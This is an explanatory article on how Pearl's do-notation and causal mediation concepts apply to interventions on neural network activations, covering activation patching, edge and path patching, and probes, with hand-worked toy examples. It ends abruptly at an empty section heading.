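# Do-notation for causal interventions on neural network activations

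## The do-operator and the neural network as a causal model

Do-notation describes experiments in which someone sets a variable to a chosen value instead of observing the value it takes. The expression do(X = x) means "set X to x and let everything that depends on X follow". The notation comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, where the computer scientist Judea Pearl made it standard. There, X is typically a drug, a habit or a policy. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs, apply the notation to activations, the values (usually vectors) that a network computes on the way from input to output. In a typical experiment, the researcher runs a language model on a sentence, overwrites one activation partway through, lets the model compute the rest as usual and records how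 the output changes. Some experiments overwrite only the copy of an activation that travels along one connection, or edge, between two components, and the notation for those builds on the ordinary case.

### Structural causal models

The do-operator acts on a structural causal model. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, builds one from four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables the model describes; a function for each described variable, which computes its value from the values of its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The model's causal graph has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes, which are called its parents.

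The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has an example that needs no probability at all, a gas grill with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and "meat cooked" runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). No equation computes the knob, the gas connection, the igniter or the presence of meat, so we have to supply those four values. The equations then determine the rest. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done.

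Now suppose someone forces the flame to 1, regardless of the gas level. We represent this by replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and keeping the other two equations. Solving the new system gives a gas level of 3, as before, and rare meat.

The do-operator do(X = x) replaces X's equation with the constant x, keeps every other equation, and solves the model again. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of X, so the intervention can only affect variables downstream of X.

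When the background variables are random, the altered model yields probabilities instead of single values. Pearl writes M_x for the model M after the replacement and defines P(y | do(x)) as the probability that M_x assigns to the outcome Y = y.

### Observing a value and setting it

The vertical bar makes P(Y | do(X = x)) look like an ordinary conditional probability, and it isn't one. P(Y | X = x) describes the cases in which X happened to equal x, and those cases may be unusual in other ways too. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, show the gap with an invented population, which they write as a short program:

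1. Exercise: X = 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0.
2. Overweight: if X = 1 then W = 0; otherwise W = 1 with probability 1/3.
3. Heart disease: if X = 1 then H = 0; otherwise H = 1 with probability 1/3, independently of W.

Half the population doesn't exercise, and a third of that half has heart disease, so the overall rate is 1/6. If a doctor observes that a patient is overweight, the patient's risk is P(H = 1 | W = 1) = 1/3, because only people who don't exercise are overweight in this population.

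To find P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)), we replace line 2 with W = 1 and run the program again. Everybody is now overweight, but line 3 doesn't use W and half the population still exercises, so the rate of heart disease is still 1/6. In the original data, overweight people have twice the average rate of heart disease, even though weight has no effect on it. This gap arises because exercise affects both weight and heart disease, and a common cause that produces such a gap is called a confounder.

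Conditioning and intervening sometimes give the same answer. Hardt and Recht rearrange the same variables so that weight comes first. A third of people are overweight, only overweight people ever exercise, half of them do, and heart disease depends on exercise as before. The risk of heart disease among overweight people is 1/6, and the risk if we set everyone to be overweight is also 1/6, compared with 5/18 in the original population. The two risks match because weight and heart disease have no common cause in this model.

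### The operator and the calculus

An epidemiologist has samples from the population and doesn't have the program. She usually can't force anyone's weight up for the sake of a study either. The question for her is whether observational data, together with a causal graph she is willing to assume, can yield P(H | do(W = 1)) anyway. Do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, is a method for answering it. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain a do:

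- Rule 1 adds or drops an observation.
- Rule 2 exchanges an action, do(Z = z), for the observation Z = z, or the reverse.
- Rule 3 adds or drops an action.

Each rule applies only if, in a copy of the graph with certain arrows deleted, the outcome is independent of the variable in question, given the other variables in the expression. The user applies the rules until the expression contains no do-operator, leaving a formula that the user can estimate from observational data.

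In the exercise example, Rule 2 would let us replace do(W = 1) with the observation W = 1 if weight and heart disease were independent in the graph without the arrows that leave W. No arrows leave W, and exercise still connects weight to heart disease, so the rule doesn't apply. Applying it anyway would give 1/3. Rule 3 lets us drop the action if the two are independent in the graph without the arrows that enter W. Removing those arrows disconnects weight from everything else, so P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)) = P(H = 1) = 1/6.

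A more familiar tool is the adjustment formula, which statisticians know as controlling for a variable. It splits the population by the value z of the parents of X, takes the conditional probability inside each slice, and averages the slices by their size:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, parents = z) × P(parents = z)

With exercise as the only parent of weight, the formula gives 0 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for do(W = 0), which is correct. It can't be evaluated for do(W = 1), because it requires the rate of heart disease among overweight people who exercise, and the population contains none. Someone with the program could still compute the answer, since line 2 accepts W = 1 whether or not exercise and being overweight ever occur together naturally.

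In 2006, Huang and Valtorta (*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*) and, independently, Shpitser and Pearl proved that the three rules of the do-calculus are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them removes the do from a causal effect, the observational distribution and the graph don't determine that effect. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that the rules follow from more basic ones, so one can reach the same results without them.

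Interpretability researchers use the do-operator but mostly not the do-calculus. They have the program itself, which Hardt and Recht describe as a much more powerful position than being able to draw samples. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts deep learning models with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and manipulate the variables inside a model "with perfect precision and accuracy". There is little reason to derive the result of an intervention from observational data when running the intervention takes one more pass through the network.

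### A trained network as a causal model

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small feedforward network, in which each layer computes its values from the layer before, as

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

where X is the input, H1 and H2 are hidden activations and Y is the output. Each part of Pearl's definition has a counterpart here. The input is the only background variable. The hidden activations and the output are the variables the model is about, and f1, f2 and f3 are their equations, with the trained weights as constants inside them. The distribution over the background variable is whatever collection of inputs the researcher decides to test.

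The network's computation is deterministic. A language model usually picks its next word by weighted random sampling, but only after the network has turned the text into scores, and these experiments measure the scores. For a fixed input and a fixed intervention, P(Y | do(H1 = h)) therefore puts all its probability on a single value of Y. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their causal models. They define an intervention as a set of variables and the constants to hold them at, and a model without loops has exactly one solution before and after the intervention. Probability returns when a researcher averages the result over many inputs, and that average describes those inputs in particular.

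Determinism also makes it easier to work out what would have happened on one particular occasion, which takes an extra step in ordinary causal inference. Hardt and Recht describe a driver who chose one of two routes, met bad traffic and wonders about the other. On an arbitrary morning, a driver sent down the other route has a 1/4 chance of clear roads. On this particular morning the chance is 1/6, because the jam is evidence that traffic was bad everywhere. To get this answer, we must update the unseen background conditions before applying the do-operator. A network run on a known prompt has no unseen conditions to update, so rerunning it with one activation overwritten gives what it would have computed on that prompt had the activation been different.

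Researchers who already have every equation in a network don't need interventions to discover its wiring. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that Pearl-style interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to all the neurons downstream, and so reproduce the architecture that the engineers specified. Geiger and colleagues concede that, in an obvious sense, everyone already knows all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. But a long list of weights explains very little to a human reader. Researchers mostly want interventions to show how much a particular behaviour, such as the model's preference for one word over another, depends on a given component, and on which inputs.

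Confounding also remains a problem even when we know the network's equations. The input is a common cause of every activation, as exercise was of weight and heart disease, so two activations can rise and fall together across prompts without either affecting the other. For the same reason, a probe (a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations) can succeed on an activation that has no effect on the output.

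### The transformer as a graph

Most networks that interpretability researchers study are transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in terms of the residual stream, a running sum to which each component adds its output. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. This vector is the stream's starting value at the token's position. A series of layers then adds to the stream, and each layer has two types of component.

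An attention head works across positions. For the position it is updating, it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their stream vectors, multiplies the result by trained matrices and adds the product to the stream. An MLP layer (Ferrando and colleagues call it a feedforward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry to give the activations of its neurons, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back. For one layer:

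stream after attention = stream before + sum of the heads' outputs

stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP(stream after attention)

A final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Each component only adds to the stream, so the final stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. The input to a component in the middle of the network is likewise the token vector plus all earlier outputs. Models also rescale the stream before each block (layer normalisation), so the contribution of each term depends somewhat on the others. In the transformer's graph, the nodes are the heads, the MLP layers, the initial token vectors and the final logits. Because each output stays in the sum, an edge runs from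 each node to every later node that takes the stream as input, however many layers apart they are.

Even a small transformer has a dense causal graph. A toy transformer with two layers, each with two attention heads and one MLP, has eight nodes, counting the input and output. Every pair of nodes has an edge between them except heads in the same layer, which don't feed each other. That makes 26 edges, even when each node covers all positions in the text.

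Ferrando and colleagues treat this graph as a causal model and write an intervention on it as f(x | do(f_c(x) = h)), which denotes the output of the model f on input x when the output of component c is replaced with h. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network into nodes, which may be whole layers or single neurons. This choice affects what counts as a direct cause because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a chosen set of variables. For example, if the nodes are heads and MLPs, a head in layer 1 has a direct edge to the MLP in layer 2. If the state of the residual stream after layer 1 is also a node, the same influence is indirect.

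### Clean and corrupted prompts, and the metric L

An experiment needs a replacement value h and a number that measures the change, and both usually come from a pair of prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is a matched text that doesn't. To study how a model recalls which country a city belongs to, a researcher might use "Paris is the capital of" as the clean prompt and "Rome is the capital of" as the corrupted one. The two prompts have the same form and almost the same grammar and topic, and each position in one run has a counterpart in the other if the tokeniser splits them the same way. Running the model on each prompt gives two complete sets of activations, and either set can supply replacement values for the other run.

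The choice of prompt pair helps determine what the experiment tests. Swapping Paris for Rome tests which components carry the identity of the city. If the whole sentence were replaced with random words, the test would also cover components that carry grammar and topic, and many more components would probably seem to matter. Ferrando and colleagues list the labour of designing such prompts among the drawbacks of this style of research.

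The metric L is a number computed from the network's output that measures the behaviour. It is often a logit difference, which is the logit of the right next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In this example, it is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy", so L should be well above zero on the clean prompt and below zero on the corrupted one. Researchers use a difference because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both countries' logits equally, such as the model's general prediction that a country's name comes next. To compare results across prompts, Asiaee rescales the score so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

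### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input, x, and four nodes:

- A = x
- D = x
- C = ReLU(2A − 1)
- Y = A + C

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Y is the output, and the metric L is Y. When the network is treated as a causal model, x is its background variable and the four lines above are its equations.

A feeds both C and Y, and C feeds Y. No component takes D as input. This is a small version of a transformer's structure. Y adds up the outputs of earlier components, as the residual stream does, and C acts like an MLP layer, adding a nonlinear function of A's output to the sum. A therefore affects the output both directly and through C.

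The clean input is x = 2 and the corrupted input is x = 0.

| Run | x | A | D | C | Y = L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the clean input, C is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so 2 of the 5 units of output come directly from A and 3 come from C. On the corrupted input, 2A − 1 is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. C is 0 for every A up to 1/2, and above that it increases by two for each unit increase in A. D equals A on every input.

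## What do(E = e) means when E is an edge

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, measure how much an edge contributes to a behaviour with the expression

|L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean)|

E is an edge, x_clean is the clean prompt, and e_corr is the value E carries when the model runs on the corrupted prompt. The expression gives the size of the change in the metric L when E alone is set to e_corr during a run on the clean prompt. Copying an activation from one run into another is called activation patching.

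### Reading the expression

Every edge has a sender, the node whose output it carries, and a receiver, the node that takes that output as input. To obtain e_corr, a researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations. She then runs the model on the clean prompt and, at the receiver of E, replaces the sender's actual output with e_corr. The model computes the rest as usual, and the metric at the end of this run is L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)). Subtracting L(x_clean), the metric from an unmodified run on the same prompt, gives the change caused by the swap.

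The vertical bar after x_clean only separates the input from the instruction to alter the computation. As in P(Y | do(X = x)), it doesn't stand for conditioning. Conditioning on E = e_corr would mean collecting the prompts on which E carries e_corr and looking at the metric on those. Here the input is fixed to one prompt, on which E would normally carry something else, so the result is a single number. Syed and colleagues say they use do-notation to emphasise that activation patching is a causal intervention.

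The outermost bars take the absolute value, so an edge that raises the logit difference by 1 when corrupted scores the same as an edge that lowers it by 1. If corrupting an edge raises the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompt pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is 0, but the average absolute effect is 1. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that effects on single nodes often cancel across prompt pairs like this, so when estimating effects they take the absolute value for each pair before averaging, as Syed and colleagues do.

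If we set E to e_clean, the value it already has on the clean prompt, the receiver gets the same numbers as before, so L(x_clean | do(E = e_clean)) equals L(x_clean) and the effect is zero. An edge can therefore be essential to the computation and still have zero effect for a particular prompt pair, if its value is the same on both prompts. For example, with "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", an edge might carry the information that a country's name comes next, and its value could be identical on both prompts.

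Each measurement of this kind takes another forward pass, which is why Syed and colleagues estimate most of them from gradients.

### An edge as a variable

Pearl's do-operator replaces a variable's equation. An edge is an arrow in the causal graph and has no equation, so do(E = e) needs an interpretation. One option is to edit the equation of the variable the edge points to. In the example network, the output is Y = A + C. To set the edge A→Y to e, we replace A with e in this equation, which gives Y = e + C. We leave every other equation unchanged, so C still depends on A.

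The other option is to give the edge its own variable. We add the equation E = A and rewrite the output as Y = E + C. The model computes what it did before, but now do(E = e) is an ordinary intervention, which replaces E = A with E = e. Both options give the same answer.

*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky et al., 2026) generalizes the second option. It splits each node's equation into one "message" per sender and a function that combines the messages. In a circuit of biological neurons, for instance, a message would be the sending neuron's activity as transformed by the synapse, and the combining function would be how the receiving neuron adds up its synaptic inputs. An edge intervention replaces the function that produces one message and leaves the sender, the other messages and the combining function unchanged. If the replacement function is a constant, the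 intervention is do(E = e).

### The swap in a transformer

Since each component of a transformer reads a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can alter an edge by swapping one term of that sum. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, give the recipe for an edge from A to B:

new input to B = old input to B − A's output on the original prompt + A's output on the other prompt

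Suppose the token vector is (1, 0), A's output is (2, 1) and one other head's output is (0, 3), so the sum is (3, 4). If A's output on the corrupted prompt is (0, 1), then B's new input is (1, 4). The other later components still receive (3, 4) directly from the stream, but those that also take B's output as input may change.

The swap takes place before the model rescales B's input, so changing A's term also changes the scale at which B receives everything else. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, rescales each input vector by dividing it by its root mean square. In our small example, the swap lowers the root mean square from about 3.54 to about 2.92, so the second entry of the vector, which is 4 both times, goes from 1.13 to 1.37 after rescaling. A real residual stream contains many more terms, and Lieberum and colleagues report that patching any single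 component in Chinchilla changed the final root mean square only slightly. They warn that this may not hold if someone deletes components in the last few layers, which contribute most of the root mean square.

We also have to specify what counts as B. An attention head computes three kinds of vector from the stream: a query for the position it is updating, and a key and a value for each position it can draw on. The head sets its weights by matching the query to the keys, then applies those weights to the values. Kramár and colleagues treat the queries, keys and values as separate nodes, so an earlier head can have three edges into the same later head. An edge into the query or the keys affects where the later head gets its information, and an edge into the values affects what information it gets. Lieberum and colleagues also treat the same head at different token positions as different nodes.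 "The edge from head A to head B" can therefore refer to several edges, and altering all of them may give a different result from altering one.

### Node and edge effects in the example network

In the example network, C = ReLU(2A − 1) and Y = A + C. The clean input gives Y = 5, and every node is 0 on the corrupted input.

On the clean input, the node intervention do(A = 0) makes C = ReLU(−1) = 0, so Y = 0 + 0 = 0, a change of −5.

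Next, we set only A→Y to 0. A is still 2, so C is still 3. Y is then 0 + 3 = 3, a change of −2. If we instead set only A→C to 0, C falls to 0 but Y still receives A = 2. Y is then 2, a change of −3.

| Intervention on the clean input | A as received by C | A as received by Y | C as received by Y | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| do(A = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
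| do(A→Y = 0) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| do(A→C = 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| do(C→Y = 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| do(D = 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Setting both of A's outgoing edges to 0 is the same as setting A to 0. The two edge effects sum to the node effect (−2 + −3 = −5) because Y adds its inputs, so removing one input doesn't change how much the other contributes. This holds even though C is a nonlinear function of A.

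C has only one receiver, so corrupting the edge C→Y has the same effect on the output as corrupting C itself. An edge intervention gives new information only when the sender has at least two receivers.

### Edge effects from node interventions alone

Kramár and colleagues define an edge effect without ever editing the input to a single receiver. With n1 as the sender and n2 as the receiver, and with their notation adapted to match the expression above, the definition has two lines:

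n2_direct = n2(x_clean | do(n1 = n1(x_corr)), do(nodes in between = their clean values))

effect of n1→n2 = L(x_clean | do(n2 = n2_direct)) − L(x_clean)

This describes two runs, both on the clean prompt:

1. Set n1 to its corrupted value, hold every node between n1 and n2 at its clean value, and record the value that n2 takes.
2. Leave n1 alone, set n2 to the recorded value, and measure L.

For a single edge, this gives the same number as swapping one term. In the first run, n2 receives n1's corrupted output. Its other inputs come either from nodes that n1 can't affect or from nodes between n1 and n2, which the researcher holds at their clean values. So n2's input is the clean sum with one term swapped, as in Lieberum and colleagues' recipe. In the second run, n2 passes on the resulting value, while all of n1's other receivers get its clean output.

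In the example network, no nodes lie between A and C, so for the edge A→C we have nothing to hold fixed. Setting A to 0 gives C = 0, and a second run with A = 2 and C = 0 gives Y = 2, a change of −3 as before. For A→Y, C lies in between, so we set A to 0 and hold C at 3, which gives Y = 3. Y is the output, so we don't need a second run. If we didn't hold C, it would fall to 0 along with A, and we would wrongly attribute the whole change of −5 to the edge A→Y.

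### Paths of more than one edge

Suppose we want to corrupt the input's influence along the path x→A→C→Y and nowhere else. Setting the edge x→A to 0 won't do, because A would then be 0 for both C and Y. Instead, we have to work along the path:

- With x = 0, A would be 0.
- With A = 0, C would be 0.
- With C = 0 and A at its clean value of 2, Y is 2.

The change is −3. Each line uses an altered value from the line before, and every input from outside the path keeps its clean value.

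Geiger and colleagues call this kind of procedure a recursive interchange intervention. An ordinary interchange intervention holds a variable at the value it takes on a different input, while a recursive one uses the value from a run that already includes an interchange intervention. These interventions can be nested to any depth.

Activation patching on chosen edges or chains of edges is usually called path patching, and it fits this scheme. In Geiger and colleagues' account, the researcher chooses senders, receivers and variables to freeze. For each receiver, she runs the network on the base input (the clean prompt, for example) with the senders set to their values from the other input and the frozen variables held at their base values, and records the receiver's value. In a final run, she sets all the receivers to their recorded values. With one sender, one receiver and everything in between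 frozen, this is the same as Kramár and colleagues' two-run procedure.

Some simpler path patching experiments don't freeze any nodes. The receiver's recorded value then includes the sender's effect through other nodes. With A as the sender and Y as the receiver, the result is −2 if C is frozen and −5 if it isn't, so a path patching result is hard to interpret without a list of the frozen nodes.

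The number of paths also grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kramár and colleagues identify each path from a node to the output by the set of later layers it passes through. A node with ten layers after it has 2^10 = 1,024 such paths. Chinchilla has 80 layers, so a node in its first layer has 2^79, or roughly 6 × 10^23. A complete survey of paths in a large model is therefore infeasible. The number of edges grows only with the square of the number of nodes, so surveying all of them would take a lot of compute but is conceivable.

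### Total, direct and indirect effects

The difference between node effects and edge effects comes from mediation analysis, the part of causal inference that asks how one variable affects another. Kramár and colleagues trace the ideas to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992 and by Pearl in 2001. In the simplest case, A affects Y both directly and through a mediator M, which stands between them. We can ask about three quantities:

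- The total effect is the change in Y when A changes for both M and Y.
- The direct effect is the change in Y when A changes for Y alone and M keeps its old value.
- The indirect effect is the change in Y when M takes the value it would have had under the new A, while Y still receives the old A.

In the example network, C is the mediator. The total effect of A on Y is −5, given by do(A = 0). The direct effect is −2, given by do(A→Y = 0), and the indirect effect is −3, given by do(A→C = 0).

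The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because Y is a sum. If we replace the output equation with Y = A × C, Y is 6 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so the total effect is −6. Corrupting A→Y alone gives 0 × 3 = 0, an effect of −6. Corrupting A→C alone gives 2 × 0 = 0, also an effect of −6. The direct and indirect effects now add up to −12, twice the total effect.

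*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) defines the direct and indirect effects differently, so that they always sum to the total effect. The indirect effect is the change in Y when the mediator takes its new value but Y still receives the old value of A. The direct effect is the further change when Y also receives the new value of A. In the multiplying network, the indirect effect is −6 and the direct effect is 0. Making the changes in the opposite order would give a direct effect of −6 and an indirect effect of 0.

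Geiger and colleagues start from the run in which A has changed everywhere and measure how much of the difference disappears when they restore one part to its old value. Restoring only the value of A that Y receives gives 2 × 0 = 0, and restoring only C gives 0 × 3 = 0. Neither removes any of the difference, so both effects are 0, even though the total effect is −6.

The definitions give different values here because a product is 0 whenever one factor is 0. Corrupting either edge makes the output 0, and when both are corrupted, repairing only one leaves it at 0. In the original network, where Y adds its inputs, all of these definitions give −2 and −3. When a network's parts interact, a researcher who reports a direct effect needs to say which value the mediator had.

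A total effect can also hide large effects along single edges. If the output were Y = C − 1.5A, it would be 0 on both inputs and do(A = 0) would change nothing. But corrupting A→Y would raise Y by 3, and corrupting A→C would lower it by 3. Kramár and colleagues found partial cancellation of this kind in the Pythia family of language models, including two nodes with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. These two are unusual, since the median ratio among nodes with any direct effect was 0.77.

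Direct and total effects also differed in Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions and measured each component's effect on the logit of the correct letter. Head 18 in layer 24 had a much larger total effect than direct effect. According to their analysis, this head moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last position in the prompt, where later heads use it to pick out the letter. Measuring only direct effects on the output would have made this head look unimportant. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, though they suggest, without having tested it, that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong. The difference may also come partly from their method, which held the final rescaling fixed when computing direct effects.

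### Conflicting values for one variable

When A→Y is set to 0 on the clean input, Y receives A = 0 but C receives A = 2. For Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, the defining feature of an edge intervention is that it can assign conflicting values of one variable to its receivers.

They describe a hierarchy of three types of intervention. A node intervention gives a variable one value for all its receivers. An edge intervention can give it a different value for each receiver, so node interventions are the special case in which all the values are the same. A path intervention sets a variable along only one chain of effects. In one of their examples, a variable W affects A, A affects both M and Y, and M affects Y. If W is set to w along W→A→M→Y, M responds to the A that w would have produced, while Y responds to the A that actually occurred. This is the same pattern as x→A→C→Y in the example network.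 Every edge is a path of length one, so edge interventions are a special case of path interventions.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen don't allow a path intervention on a set of paths in which one path is the beginning of another, because the assigned values could conflict. For example, if we assigned one value of x to the path x→A and another to x→A→C, both values would apply to the edge from x to A on the way to C.

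Conflicting values are a serious problem with patients. In one of Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's examples, the treatment A is one of two drugs, M is a dangerous side effect, and Y is survival. To find out how much of the difference between the drugs is due to the side effect, we want to know how patients would fare if they took drug a′ but had the side effects of drug a, written Y(a′, M(a)). A doctor can't give a patient one drug for the purposes of the side effect and another for everything else.

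Sometimes the treatment itself can be separated into components with different effects. If smoking affected heart disease only through nicotine, switching to nicotine-free cigarettes would have the same effect on heart disease as not smoking, while leaving the other effects of smoking in place. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen advise discussing edge interventions only where such a separation is at least conceivable.

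When nobody can carry out the separation, researchers have to infer the result from other data, and this takes assumptions that they can't check. An invented case shows why. Suppose that drug a causes the side effect in half of all patients but never kills anybody. Drug a′ never causes the side effect, but if patients on a′ got it for some other reason, half of them would die. Trials could establish all of this. They couldn't establish whether the half who would get the side effect from a is the same half who would die of it on a′:

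- If the two halves are the same people, 1/2 of patients would die under Y(a′, M(a)).
- If the two halves don't overlap, nobody would die.
- If the two traits are independent, 1/4 would die.

To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know how the same patient responds to drug a and to drug a′ under otherwise identical conditions.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen distinguish two causal models that treat this problem differently. The "single world" model, due to Robins, assumes independence only between responses to one consistent set of interventions. Researchers could in principle test these assumptions with an ideal randomised trial. The "multiple worlds" model, due to Pearl, also assumes independence between responses to conflicting interventions, such as M(a) and Y(a′, m), where m is some fixed state of the side effect. In the invented case, this model would give the answer 1/4.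 Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that the single world model is enough to work out the results of node interventions from observational data when all the variables in the graph are observed. Results of edge interventions that can't be rewritten as node interventions require the multiple worlds model, and results of path interventions that can't be rewritten as edge interventions can't be worked out even with that model.

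They mention an exception for some kinds of unit, such as logic gates in a digital circuit, where one may be able to construct the responses to conflicting interventions explicitly. A logic gate always gives the same output for the same inputs, so an engineer can try one setting and then the other.

A neural network is in the same position. To compute the effect of A→C in the example network, we run it with A = 0, record C, and run it again with A = 2 and C fixed at the recorded value. The first run doesn't affect the second. We don't need an assumption about how C's response to one value of A relates to Y's response to another, because we can compute both. In principle, path interventions only require more runs. How much we learn from combinations that no input produces, such as A = 0 with C = 3, remains a separate question.

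### When edge interventions reveal more than node interventions

Orujlu and colleagues argue that edge interventions can distinguish mechanisms that node interventions can't. They compare two models with inputs x, y and z and output W. The first computes x(y + z), an addition followed by a multiplication, and the second computes xy + xz, two multiplications followed by an addition.

By the distributive law, both models give the same W for every choice of x, y and z, so we can't distinguish them by intervening on the inputs. Let x = 2 and y = z = 1, so that W = 4 in both models. Then set the edge from x to the first multiplication to 3. The first model has only one multiplication, so its output is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. In the second model, the other multiplication still receives x = 2, so the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

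This result depends on which node interventions we allow. Orujlu and colleagues assume that nobody can observe or set the intermediate results, namely the sum y + z in the first model and the products xy and xz in the second. Such limits are common in biology. They also test a related case in a detailed simulation of the human retina. They blocked 40% of the connections from light-sensitive cells to the next layer and strengthened the rest to compensate. When they fixed the voltage of a single light-sensitive cell, the altered retina behaved much like the original. When they set the strength of every working connection to the same test value, the two retinas differed more. The average statistical distance between them was 0.131, compared with 0.044 for the voltage interventions. They ran each condition on only two simulated patches of retina and left significance testing for later, so the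 threefold gap is best taken as an illustration.

Researchers can read and overwrite the intermediate results in an artificial network, so node interventions are enough to distinguish the two formulas. In the second model, we can overwrite the product xy with 3, the value it would have if x were 3. The output becomes 3 + 2 = 5, as it did under the edge intervention. In the first model, we correspondingly overwrite the only product with 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, which makes the output 6. Kramár and colleagues' definition likewise turns any edge intervention into a node intervention on the receiver, with a value taken from an earlier run.

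## Observational studies: what correlation with an activation shows

In an observational study, researchers run a network on many inputs, record its activations without changing them, and look for a relationship between an activation and something else they know about each run, such as a property of the input or the model's output. For example, an activation might be high mostly on pictures of dogs, or mostly when the model's answer is right. These results describe P(Y | E = e), which can differ greatly from P(Y | do(E = e)), as it did for weight and heart disease.

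Class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class of input than to the others, is an early example of a correlation that poorly predicts a neuron's importance. A neuron that responds only to dogs may be unimportant for recognising dogs. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a test in which researchers removed neurons from a classifier and measured the loss of accuracy. The neurons whose removal did the most damage were as likely to have unclear class preferences as clear ones. Selectivity was also only weakly correlated with the loss of accuracy on the class most affected by each removal, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a single class, but many were unimportant.

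### How a probe works

With a probe, researchers can look for a property that is spread across a whole vector of activations. Training one takes three steps:

1. Run the model on inputs with known labels, such as words tagged as nouns or verbs, and store the activation vector h for each.
2. Use some of these examples to fit a classifier that predicts the label from h.
3. Measure how often the classifier is right on the remaining examples.

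In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b). Step 2 sets W and b, and g (typically softmax) turns Wh + b into a prediction. The weights of the model under study don't change.

The accuracy in step 3 needs a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on BERT, an early transformer language model. Their probe for named entities (people, places and so on) was 93.5% accurate, but always guessing the most common label would have been 86.1% accurate. Their probe for broad parts of speech was slightly less accurate, at 92.3%, but its baseline was only 31.8%. Some researchers instead report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

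A probe can also do well by learning the labels itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary but consistent label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 90% on parts of speech and 85% on arbitrary labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 90% is weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

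Flexible probes make this problem worse. A model's input determines everything the model computes, so in principle a powerful enough classifier could predict the model's answer from the raw text. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, which can do little computation of their own. But a linear probe may miss a property the model stores in a nonlinear form, so low accuracy doesn't show that the property is absent.

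Probe results are harder to interpret when properties are correlated. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, note that many words almost always belong to the same grammatical category. A probe for grammatical category may therefore rely on information about which word it is, even if the model doesn't represent the category separately. They also warn against comparing the accuracies of different probes. In one speech model, their probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't mean that the speaker influences the activations more. They instead predict the activations from a set of known properties and measure how much worse the prediction gets when they leave one out. This method controls for correlations among the properties in the set, but, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, it is still observational.

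### Conditioning and intervening in the example network

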